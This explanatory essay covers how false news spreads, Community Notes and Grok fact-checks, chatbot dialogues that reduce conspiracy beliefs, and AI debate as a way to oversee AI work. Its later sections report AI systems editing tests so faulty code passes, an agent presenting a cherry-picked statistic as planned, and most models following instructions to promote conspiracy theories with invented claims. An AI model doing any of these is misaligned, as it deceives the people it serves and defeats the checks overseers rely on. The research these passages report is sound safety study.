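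The researchers studied about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some three million people. A cascade is one original tweet and all the retweets that descend from it, so a rumour that ten people post separately has ten cascades. The researchers relied on six fact-checking websites, including Snopes and PolitiFact, to decide which stories were true. They collected replies that linked to one of these sites, found the tweet each reply was answering, and labelled that tweet true, false or mixed according to the site's verdict. The sites agreed with each other 95 to 98 per cent of the time.

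True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers than those who spread true ones, and had joined Twitter more recently. After allowing for such differences, Vosoughi and his colleagues estimated that people were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally.

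A modest difference in how often people share a story can make a large difference to how far it gets. Suppose each person who posts or reposts it prompts R further reposts on average. If R is less than 1, the story eventually dies out, and the average number of people who share it is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

When R is 0.5, an average of two people share the story. Raising R by 70 per cent, to 0.85, more than triples that average, to 6.7.

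### Which stories the comparison covered

The study's main sample included a true story only if someone had doubted it enough for a fact-checker to investigate. This left out undisputed news, such as a royal wedding or a World Cup win, which spreads very widely. The study therefore compares false stories with disputed true ones, which many newspapers missed when they reported that lies travel faster than the truth.

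Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They had three students check 13,240 more cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and the false ones again spread further and faster. But an algorithm for detecting rumours had selected these stories, so this sample also left out news that nobody would call a rumour.

Counting by cascade may also exaggerate the advantage of false stories. A larger share of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades, and a true story can reach many people this way even if each cascade stays small. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true rumours got more shares each than false ones.

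The original study also reported that false stories spread in a different pattern from true ones, through longer chains of people. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). They compared true and false cascades of the same size, because large cascades tend to be both longer and broader than small ones, whatever they are about. The difference in pattern almost entirely disappeared.

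False stories in the data still spread to more people. Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that they are more "infectious": each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on. They don't spread through longer chains than true stories that reach as many people, so if X put a warning on every story that had come through a long chain, it would slow those true stories just as much. Ugander prefers measures that make people less willing to share falsehoods in particular, such as asking them to think about accuracy first.

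### Novelty and outrage

Vosoughi and his colleagues suspected that people share false stories because the stories are new to them. They sampled about 25,000 tweets that some 5,000 users who had spread rumours could have seen in the 60 days before they did so. A computer model sorted the words of the tweets into 200 topics. False rumours differed more from these earlier tweets than true ones did, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. This makes sense, because people who invent stories can make them as surprising as they like, while reporters are limited to what happened. But the researchers did not claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

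In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues analysed more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. On Twitter, the odds of an outraged response were on average 1.9 times as high for links to unreliable news sources as for links to trustworthy ones. Posts that provoked outrage also got more shares, whether or not the source was trustworthy.

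The researchers then ran two experiments with headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false. In one, 730 Americans said how likely they were to share each headline. They were more willing to share the outrageous ones, and about equally willing to share true and false ones. In the other, 745 people judged the headlines' accuracy, and on average they rated the true ones as more accurate. So people can often tell when a story is doubtful, but this may not stop them from sharing it. McLoughlin and his colleagues suggest that people share outrageous stories partly to show which side they are on, and that if challenged, they can say the story would be outrageous if true.

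Facebook's data fit this explanation only loosely. Links that drew more angry reactions were also shared more by people who hadn't opened them, but so were links that drew other emotional reactions. An earlier study, *Anger makes fake news viral online* (Chuai and Zhao, 2020), gave anger a bigger role, attributing the faster spread of false news on Twitter and the Chinese site Weibo to the greater anger it carries. Outrage also helps true stories, and it probably helps false ones mainly because their writers can put in as much of it as they want.

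Sharing a false story also carries little risk to a person's reputation. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, argues that people usually have a reason to be truthful, because others stop trusting them if they aren't. Reposting weakens this reason, since it isn't clear whether the reposter is vouching for the claim. When a television host challenged Donald Trump in 2015 over false crime statistics he had retweeted, Trump answered, "am I gonna check every statistic?" The original poster may not have checked the claim, and everyone who reposts it can say that checking wasn't their job.

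### The case that false news hardly matters

Many researchers think the public greatly overestimates the problem. Americans guess that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation, according to Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. Measured exposure is far lower. Around the 2016 election, untrustworthy websites accounted for 5.9 per cent of Americans' visits to news sites. When researchers included television, fake news sites made up about 0.1 per cent of what Americans read and watched.

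Large numbers can mislead because the platforms are so large. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, a figure that newspapers quoted widely. These posts made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000.

A few people also account for most of the exposure. During the 2016 campaign, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites, so the average member of that group saw about 400 times as many as the average user outside it. Budak and colleagues argue that such people mostly seek this material out, and that recommendation algorithms on average push users towards more moderate content.

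Shares are a poor guide to what people see, which weakens conclusions drawn from retweets. In one American study, fake news sites received 7.0 per cent of clicks on links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, but only 2.5 per cent of clicks in representative data. People also share stories they don't believe, so share counts don't measure how many people a story has misled.

In *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022), the philosopher Dan Williams offers an explanation of why people seek out bad information. People want to hold some beliefs for reasons other than their truth, such as comfort or loyalty to a group. But nobody can simply decide to believe something. Offering someone money to believe that the moon is made of cheese wouldn't work, because they would still need reasons to think it was true. When many people want reasons for the same belief, pundits and websites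 compete to supply them, and get money, attention and status in return.

If Williams is right, refuting one argument doesn't do much good, because people will still want to hold the belief and somebody will supply another argument. This could explain why the suspected cause of autism moved from the MMR vaccine to mercury and then to aluminium. His theory also suggests that refuting has some value, since people who need reasons will find a belief harder to keep if they run out of plausible ones. Williams calls the theory speculative, and it fits committed partisans better than the newcomers to the AIDS-denial forum, many of whom had test results they couldn't explain.

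### Misleading stories that are true

The sceptics' figures mostly count visits to unreliable websites or exposure to stories that fact-checkers have labelled false. Budak and her colleagues accept that this can cause errors in both directions, because unreliable sites also publish true stories and reliable sites sometimes publish false ones. A bigger difficulty is that a story can mislead without containing a false statement. Williams similarly says in LSE's *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* (2022) that strictly false claims may be a small part of what people read, but that much of the rest is biased or low-quality. Scientific American describes a vigorous academic dispute over how large the problem is, and much of it depends on whether such material counts as misinformation.

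A 2024 study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured views of vaccine links on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false or misleading got 8.7 million views, or 0.3 per cent of the total. A single Chicago Tribune article got about 55 million, more than six times as many. Its headline said that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the authorities were investigating.

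The headline was accurate, but many readers would take it as evidence that the vaccine was dangerous. With millions of people getting vaccinated, some would have died within two weeks anyway. Allen and her colleagues used survey experiments to estimate how much each link would lower people's willingness to get vaccinated. Flagged links had a larger predicted effect per view than unflagged ones. But far more people saw the unflagged links that encouraged doubt, so the total effect of those links was 46 times as large. These are predictions about intentions, so nobody knows how many people stayed unvaccinated because of the links.

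This result supports part of the sceptics' case, that outright falsehood reached few people. Watts also co-wrote the paper with Budak. But bad information on social media can still do significant harm, because even rare falsehoods can matter if a small group acts on them, as when a few per cent of parents refuse the measles vaccine.

A fact-checker may find nothing false to refute in the Tribune's headline, but readers still need context, such as how many deaths to expect among vaccinated people by chance. X has a system called Community Notes for adding such context.

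### How X chooses a note

Volunteers write short notes for posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political side attach notes to everything the other side posted. Community Notes instead looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. It scores the ratings as 1, 0.5 or 0 and models each one as

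predicted rating = baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is the same for all ratings. The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, and their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The program finds the viewpoints by looking for the values that best fit everyone's ratings, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It also penalises large values, more heavily for the rater and note terms than for the viewpoints, so it attributes a high rating to shared politics where it can.

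The note term is what remains after the model accounts for generous raters and shared viewpoints. In the version Twitter published in 2022, a note generally appeared if this term reached about 0.4. X has since added many more rules.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5, all the rater terms are zero, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Two notes could then get these ratings:

| | Partisan note | Note that both sides like |
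|---|---|---|
| Note term | 0 | 0.45 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.45 | 0 |
| Rating from a person at +1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rating from a person at −1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average if 90% of raters are at +1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The partisan note has a high average only because most of the raters share its viewpoint. Its note term is zero, so it doesn't appear, no matter how many more people from the same side vote for it. This scoring method is a practical answer to Goldman's problem of the guru and his followers, because agreement between people who normally disagree is better evidence than the same number of votes from people who think alike.

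The method still measures agreement, not truth. An accurate note stays hidden if one side rejects it, which is most likely on the subjects where people disagree most. Some raters also have more influence than others. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small group of very active raters affects how stable the system's results are.

### What a note does, and when

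In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. A note appeared on only 6,757 of them (17 per cent). For each of these, the researchers combined posts without notes into an average that matched its growth until the note appeared, then compared the two over the next 48 hours.

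Notes cut further reposts by 46 per cent, likes by 44 per cent and views by 13.5 per cent. Over a post's whole life, however, they cut reposts by only 12 per cent. The two figures for reposts imply that about three quarters of them would have happened before the note appeared. Half the notes took more than about 23 hours, and the delay made a large difference:

| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts |
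|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Notes that came after more than 47 hours were followed by 14 per cent more new views and 27 per cent more new replies than expected, perhaps because they drew attention to posts that people had forgotten. The comparison between fast and slow notes shows only a correlation, since posts that get a note quickly may differ in other ways. But late notes would still be at a disadvantage, because they can't undo earlier reposts.

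Notes also shortened the chains of reposts by more than the drop in reposts would explain. Slaughter and colleagues think notes may have more influence on people who get a post from a stranger than on the author's followers, who are more likely to share his views or feel loyal to him. Simple wording seemed to help. Notes that a ten-year-old could read cut later reposts by 47 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for notes at the reading level of the last years of school.

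*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, similarly concludes that notes nearly halve reposts once they appear but often appear too late. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) finds that people tend to post corrections in the replies before a note appears. These replies don't have to wait for both sides to agree, but readers have to scroll down to find them and then decide whom to trust.

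Notes don't seem to change the behavior of the people they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports that corrected users kept posting at much the same rate, although their posts drew fewer replies in the first week after a correction. A note can also provoke outrage at the person who posted the falsehood. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) suggests that this outrage may discourage people from spreading falsehoods but also deepen political divisions.

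### When people doubt what is true

X users can also ask Grok, the site's AI model, to check a post by replying with a question such as "is this true?" They usually get an answer within about a minute. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 of these requests from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts in their final sample that Grok judged true or false, it called 51.4 per cent true.

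Grok's verdicts aren't always right. In a sample of posts, Perplexity, another AI model, gave the same verdict for 84 per cent of those Grok rated "true" and 80 per cent of those it rated "false". The share of true posts changed little when the researchers used Perplexity's verdicts instead. Some people asked Grok in order to mock the poster, but leaving out insincere requests raised the share only to 53 per cent. The share excludes posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict or none, about a fifth of those it replied to.

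A reader who took such a question as a sign that a post was false would therefore be wrong about half the time. Doubting a true claim takes as little effort as making a false one. The question "Is this true?" is even shorter than the slogan about monkeys, but anyone defending the claim has to find the evidence.

Community Notes gives readers almost no help in identifying accurate posts. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts in the sample were not misleading, and raters called these notes helpful more often than notes that criticised posts (61 per cent of ratings against 50). X displayed none of them, because its rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. In 2022 Twitter had temporarily stopped giving such notes any status, after raters often said that the posts didn't need a note. Professional fact-checkers also concentrate on falsehoods, and only 8 per cent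 of the verdicts in a large collection from 39 organisations were "true".

Even false posts seldom got a note. Notes appeared on 968 of the 29,294 posts in the final sample, or 3.3 per cent. They appeared on 7.0 per cent of the posts that Grok rated false and 1.6 per cent of those it rated true. Marking only some false posts may also mislead readers, because an earlier experiment found that warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate.

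On posts that did display a note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, which took a median of 59 seconds to answer. The 7.3 hours isn't comparable with the 23 hours in 2023, because Wack and Warren measured from the first request and not from the time of the post. Grok is fast partly because nobody has to agree with its answers before they appear. But only 30 per cent of them named a source or gave a link, so most readers had to trust the answer or check it themselves.

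Wack and Warren suggest that X test showing notes that confirm a post, provided they meet the same standard as critical notes. The software change would be small, but deciding what to confirm would be harder. For example, a note confirming that the Tribune's headline about the doctor was accurate would be correct, but it could make readers more afraid of the vaccine.

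## Chatbots that argue with believers in conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an AI model argued with people who already believed a conspiracy theory, whereas Grok gives a quick verdict to anyone who asks about a post. One participant thought aliens had appeared at a Miami mall. According to news reports, the police had gone there because of a fight among juveniles, but the participant couldn't see why that would take every officer in the city.

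The model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, answered that police often send many officers to a crowded place in case trouble spreads, and that a costume or an edited video could explain the footage. The participant asked why the place was so brightly lit and why the police had arrested nobody. After one more answer, the participant agreed that it was probably "just an overblown altercation". During the conversation, the participant's belief in the theory fell from 78 to 12 on a scale from 0 to 100. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reprints the exchange.

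Most participants' beliefs changed much less. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, still closer to belief than disbelief. About one participant in four gave up the theory, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024).

Each participant first described a theory in their own words and explained why they believed it. The model turned this into a short statement, which the participant rated before and after a three-round conversation lasting 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned other believers to chat with the model about something unrelated. Their main analyses cover 2,044 people. The fall in belief was still there two months later, whereas the effects of ordinary corrections often fade within weeks. Belief in theories the conversation hadn't mentioned also fell.

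The two experiments had effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 or 0.5 for ordinary corrections of false claims about science. This comparison exaggerates the chatbot's advantage because the researchers studied only people who already believed a theory. Their starting scores were therefore close together, and a ten-point fall equals more standard deviations when scores vary less.

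The published data also had errors. In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about them. In *Editorial Expression of Concern*, Phelan explains that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the article described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The article had counted 2,190 believers. Costello and his co-authors say that the corrected results have the same direction and about the same size. Brendan Nyhan, whose 2010 experiments started the worry about backfire effects, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result twice.

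### What a chatbot changes for the refuter

Few people could have prepared an answer to a conspiracy theory about the Miami mall. David Rand told Nieman Lab that it would be impossible in practice to find a human expert who could answer every theory participants might name. A chatbot can attempt an answer to any claim within seconds, even one that nobody has catalogued. Its replies stay patient however many believers it has answered, and it keeps replying under the kind of abuse that drives some scientists out of public debate.

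A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the chatbot claims checked as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But this kind of check is a poor test of answers like those in the Miami conversation, where the model had almost no information about the incident. It gave possible explanations, such as a costume, a prank or two police shifts overlapping. These are hard to mark as false, even if they have nothing to do with what happened.

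A chatbot can't make anyone talk to it. The participants had signed up for an online study without knowing that it was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. In the experiments on British politics by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average. That suggests some people enjoy these conversations once they have started. The researchers doubt that many would continue them outside a survey.

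### Facts, length and friendliness

A chatbot could change people's minds by being polite, by being well informed, or by listening to them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which of these mattered by removing one feature at a time. Its two experiments had 2,193 participants, all of whom had rated their belief in their conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100 beforehand.

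| Experiment | What participants got | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Full conversation | 10.9 |
| First | Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| First | Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
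| Second | Full conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that made a clear difference. In that version, the model still told participants that their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed both facts and logical argument, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

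The other features could still matter a little. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, which is more than half the full effect. A warning that reduced the effect by two points would probably have gone undetected.

Surprisingly, Costello and colleagues found that conversations with shorter replies were 2.7 points more effective after adjusting for starting beliefs, with an interval from 1.5 points less effective to 6.9 points more effective. These conversations contained 8.5 fewer claims, so at the rate of 0.3 points per claim in the British political experiments, they should have been about 2.6 points less effective. Perhaps the number of claims matters less when the first few already answer the reasons a person gave. The rate for political arguments may also not apply to conspiracy theories.

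One tailored message had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation, although the true figure could be from 58 to 101 per cent. Hackenburg and his co-authors found that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message had 66 to 71 per cent of the effect. These results are consistent and suggest that a refuter can get most of the benefit without waiting for the believer to reply.

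### Answering each person's own reasons

Every version of the conversation in *Just the Facts* took account of the reasons participants had given. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether this tailoring matters. One experiment ran 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and another ran 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants argued with a model about their own theory of the event, some read a list of the known facts, and some chatted about another subject.

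The argument lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the unrelated chat. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list lowered belief by only about one point each time, much less than the tailored message in *Just the Facts*. But very little was known about either event, so the list may have failed because there were few facts to include.

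The experiments on British politics suggest that tailoring matters less. Giving the model information about a person in advance, including their reasons for their view, never added more than one point. But even without this information, a model can respond to what someone writes during the conversation, so the experiments don't show what would happen if it ignored the person's reasons altogether.

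Oddly, a method based on facts worked even when so few were available. After the attack on Trump, the chatbot relied less on evidence. It more often pointed out that gaps in public knowledge are not signs of a plot, and asked people what would count as evidence for their suspicions. This puts the burden of proof on the claimant, and it seems to have persuaded some people who weren't scientists or mathematicians. But it did not increase their trust in the official explanation of the shooting, perhaps because no clear one existed yet.

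The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attack, police found another gunman on Trump's property. Among participants who returned, those who had argued with the model had about half the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth about the new incident. The Kirk experiment had no such effect on beliefs about a later church shooting in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower a month later.

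### Whether it matters that an AI is speaking

Chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by a similar amount when people thought they were talking to a human expert, according to *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025). The study, with 955 participants, tested whether people defer to chatbots because they think machines are neutral. The full title of *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* goes further and describes the effect as happening "despite" the chatbots being perceived as AI.

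Trust in AI helps somewhat. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, each extra point of trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was associated with 2.1 more points of belief change. Even people with fairly low trust changed their beliefs by 10.7 points. A human who knew the same facts might therefore do about as well, but no human knows the facts about every theory.

Chatbots could also persuade people whose beliefs were tied to political loyalty. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that answered their particular claims worked better than telling them the claims were wrong. Tailoring the argument to their values worked about as well as tailoring the information. Those who believed most strongly changed most, though they also had more room to change.

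These people, like those in the experiments after the shootings, were survey participants. The studies extend the original result to new events and to committed partisans, but they don't show whether believers would start such a conversation on their own.

### When the chatbot argues for the conspiracy

Someone promoting a conspiracy theory can use the same technology. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The comparison is fair because unsure people's belief has about as much room to rise as to fall. Another AI model rated about 91 per cent of the theories false.

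| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

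In the first two experiments, the models were about as successful at arguing for the theories as against them. Claude and Grok did slightly better arguing for them, and Gemini did better arguing against them. Truth therefore gave no consistent advantage when the models were free to invent evidence. The standard GPT-4o agreed to promote a conspiracy theory 97 per cent of the time, so its safeguards rarely stopped it.

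When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for a theory, however, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6 per cent. Participants whose chatbot had been told to argue for their theory ended up believing it 14 points less.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting the theory, partly because it then failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations. In some of these, it began presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, 64 per cent of the standard version's. The instruction barely reduced its effect when it argued against the theory.

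When both sides had to be honest, the refuter moved people about three points more than the claimant. This is probably the best measure here of how much truth helps, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. The interval ran from almost zero to six points, so the advantage may be very small.

An honest advocate can still persuade people of a false theory by mentioning only some of the true facts and leaving out their context, as the Chicago Tribune's headline about the doctor did.

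Participants also liked the model that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger than those of the model that argued against their theory, and said they got more new information from it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even if its information is "ridiculously wrong". A friendly manner doesn't seem necessary for refuting false claims, since the model in *Just the Facts* did as well when it left out most of the rapport-building.

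### Why persuasive models become less accurate

In the British political experiments, models became less accurate as they became more persuasive, even when nobody told them to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions, including telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. But under this instruction, only 62 per cent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the others.

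They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive models, instructions and training:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The average conversation therefore contained about 0.9 inaccurate claims, and the most persuasive conversations contained about 6.6. A refuter would have about seven times as many claims to correct in one of the most persuasive conversations, even though it was less than twice as persuasive as the average one.

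The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The conspiracy experiments fit this, since Claude raised belief more than Gemini did even though its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's. Someone who ignores the truth may gain mainly by always having more to say. This matters most for theories with little real evidence, because an honest advocate would soon have to repeat himself.

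The political effects also faded faster than those in the 2024 conspiracy study, with only 36 to 42 per cent of the change remaining after a month. Perhaps it is easier to permanently change a specific belief about an event, such as why the police went to a mall, than an opinion on a policy that people hear argued about every week.

### Where the refuter did better

Arguing for a conspiracy theory changed average belief about as much as arguing against it. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The case for a theory persuaded more people that it might have some truth to it, while the case against persuaded fewer people but led more of them to drop the theory almost completely.

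The chatbot arguing against the theory had a bigger advantage in changing what people would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. When arguing for the theory, Claude and Grok raised the share who would publish a supporting post by less than nine points, and Gemini had no clear effect.

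People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. The experiments on outrageous headlines seem to suggest the opposite, but the participants here had to write the claim themselves instead of sharing someone else's. They didn't publish anything, because the researchers thought it would be unethical to encourage posts that supported the theories.

### How far cheap answers make up for cheap claims

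Chatbots can write a refutation at almost no cost, but they have done much less to reduce the time it takes to hear one. Suppose a conversation costs two cents to generate, slightly more than a machine-written false article, and somebody wants to reach a million believers. Generating the text would cost $20,000. But each believer would spend 8.4 minutes on the conversation, compared with perhaps a few seconds on the false posts they had read. That adds up to 140,000 hours, and paying the believers $10 an hour for their time would cost $1.4 million.

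Most believers will probably not talk to such a chatbot if nobody pays them. If one in 20 agrees, and the conversation lowers that person's belief by 13 points more than an unrelated chat would, average belief among all believers falls by only 0.65 points. A single tailored message would reach more people if it appeared where they were already looking. MIT Sloan suggests that search engines could show accurate AI answers to people who search for conspiracy-related terms.

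Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, some of them about politics, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human debaters. Refutations can therefore reach a large audience that has chosen to use chatbots, provided that the companies running the chatbots want them to be accurate. A company that wanted to mislead people could reach the same audience, and most of the models in the conspiracy experiments followed instructions to mislead people.

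Outside an experiment, people may hear both sides. The first experiment gives some idea of the effect, because participants whom GPT-4o had misled then had a second conversation, in which they learned of the deception and had the false claims corrected. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. People who had heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below where they had started, so hearing the false case first seems to have roughly halved the effect of the refutation.

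Even this result is probably too favourable to the refuter, who spoke last, answered within minutes, and could truthfully tell participants that the first speaker had set out to deceive them. A more realistic test would let both sides reach the same people repeatedly for several weeks, let those people ignore either side, and measure what they believed and posted at the end.

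## AI debate and the argument whose flaw nobody can find

When chatbots argued about conspiracy theories, the researchers could usually find out which side was wrong. People who train AI systems often find this harder. They rate a system's answers and adjust it to give more answers like those they rated highly. If they can't tell good work from bad, the system may learn to produce work that only looks good.

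*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing a social science research project. The agent could calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups of people, then report the most surprising one as if it had been looking for that from the start. An expert might have to go through all the code and data to notice. In software tasks, AI systems have already edited tests so that faulty code passes, and some that learned to cheat this way then behaved dishonestly in unrelated work.

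In AI debate, a second AI system looks for such faults and a person decides between the two systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this for work that people can neither do themselves nor judge when they see it.

### The rules of the game

In AI debate, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train both systems to win. After training, users could ask for an answer without holding a debate, because the system should already give the answer it could best defend. Human judges are expensive, so another model could learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates.

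Researchers usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. In one example from Irving and his co-authors, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge may prefer Bali because it is warmer, until Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear everything about Alaska and Bali, because the debate has narrowed to whether the passport can arrive in time.

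Debaters can narrow down a technical question in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) imagine one system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function gives the wrong result. The coder goes through the function line by line, and the reviewer disputes a line that uses ready-made code. The coder quotes the documentation for that code, and the reviewer answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

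The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is the opposite of Brandolini's law. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test in each setting and did not say that it always holds.

The rules of AI debate remove some of the advantages that Duane Gish had, because a debater can win by exposing a single flaw, whereas in competitive debating between people, a speaker loses marks for leaving arguments unanswered. Neither system has to defend a falsehood, since both can give the same answer. But judges may find it hard to follow these rules. If one debater makes a moving point and a false one, and the opponent exposes the false one, the judge may still believe the moving one.

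### What a simple judge could decide

Irving and colleagues backed up their claim with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem needs as it gets bigger. They replaced the human judge with a simple program, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Without help, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If one AI system supplies an answer for it to check, H can also deal with problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two debaters, Alice has a winning strategy if

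there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that, for every x₄ … H(question, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) = "yes"

Here x₁ and x₃ are Alice's statements, and x₂ and x₄ are Bob's replies. If longer questions can have longer debates and both sides play perfectly, H can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Nearly all experts believe that many of these problems are far harder than anything H could check with one helper.

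Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500. She then has to say how many of them are below 500,000. The true counts are 41,538 below and 36,960 above, so her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob picks a half she has wrong, and Alice has to split it again. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can catch an error of two in a count of nearly 80,000 with some subtraction and one easy test.

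For much the same reason, a novice can judge a game of Go between two experts by counting the score at the end, even without knowing which moves were good.

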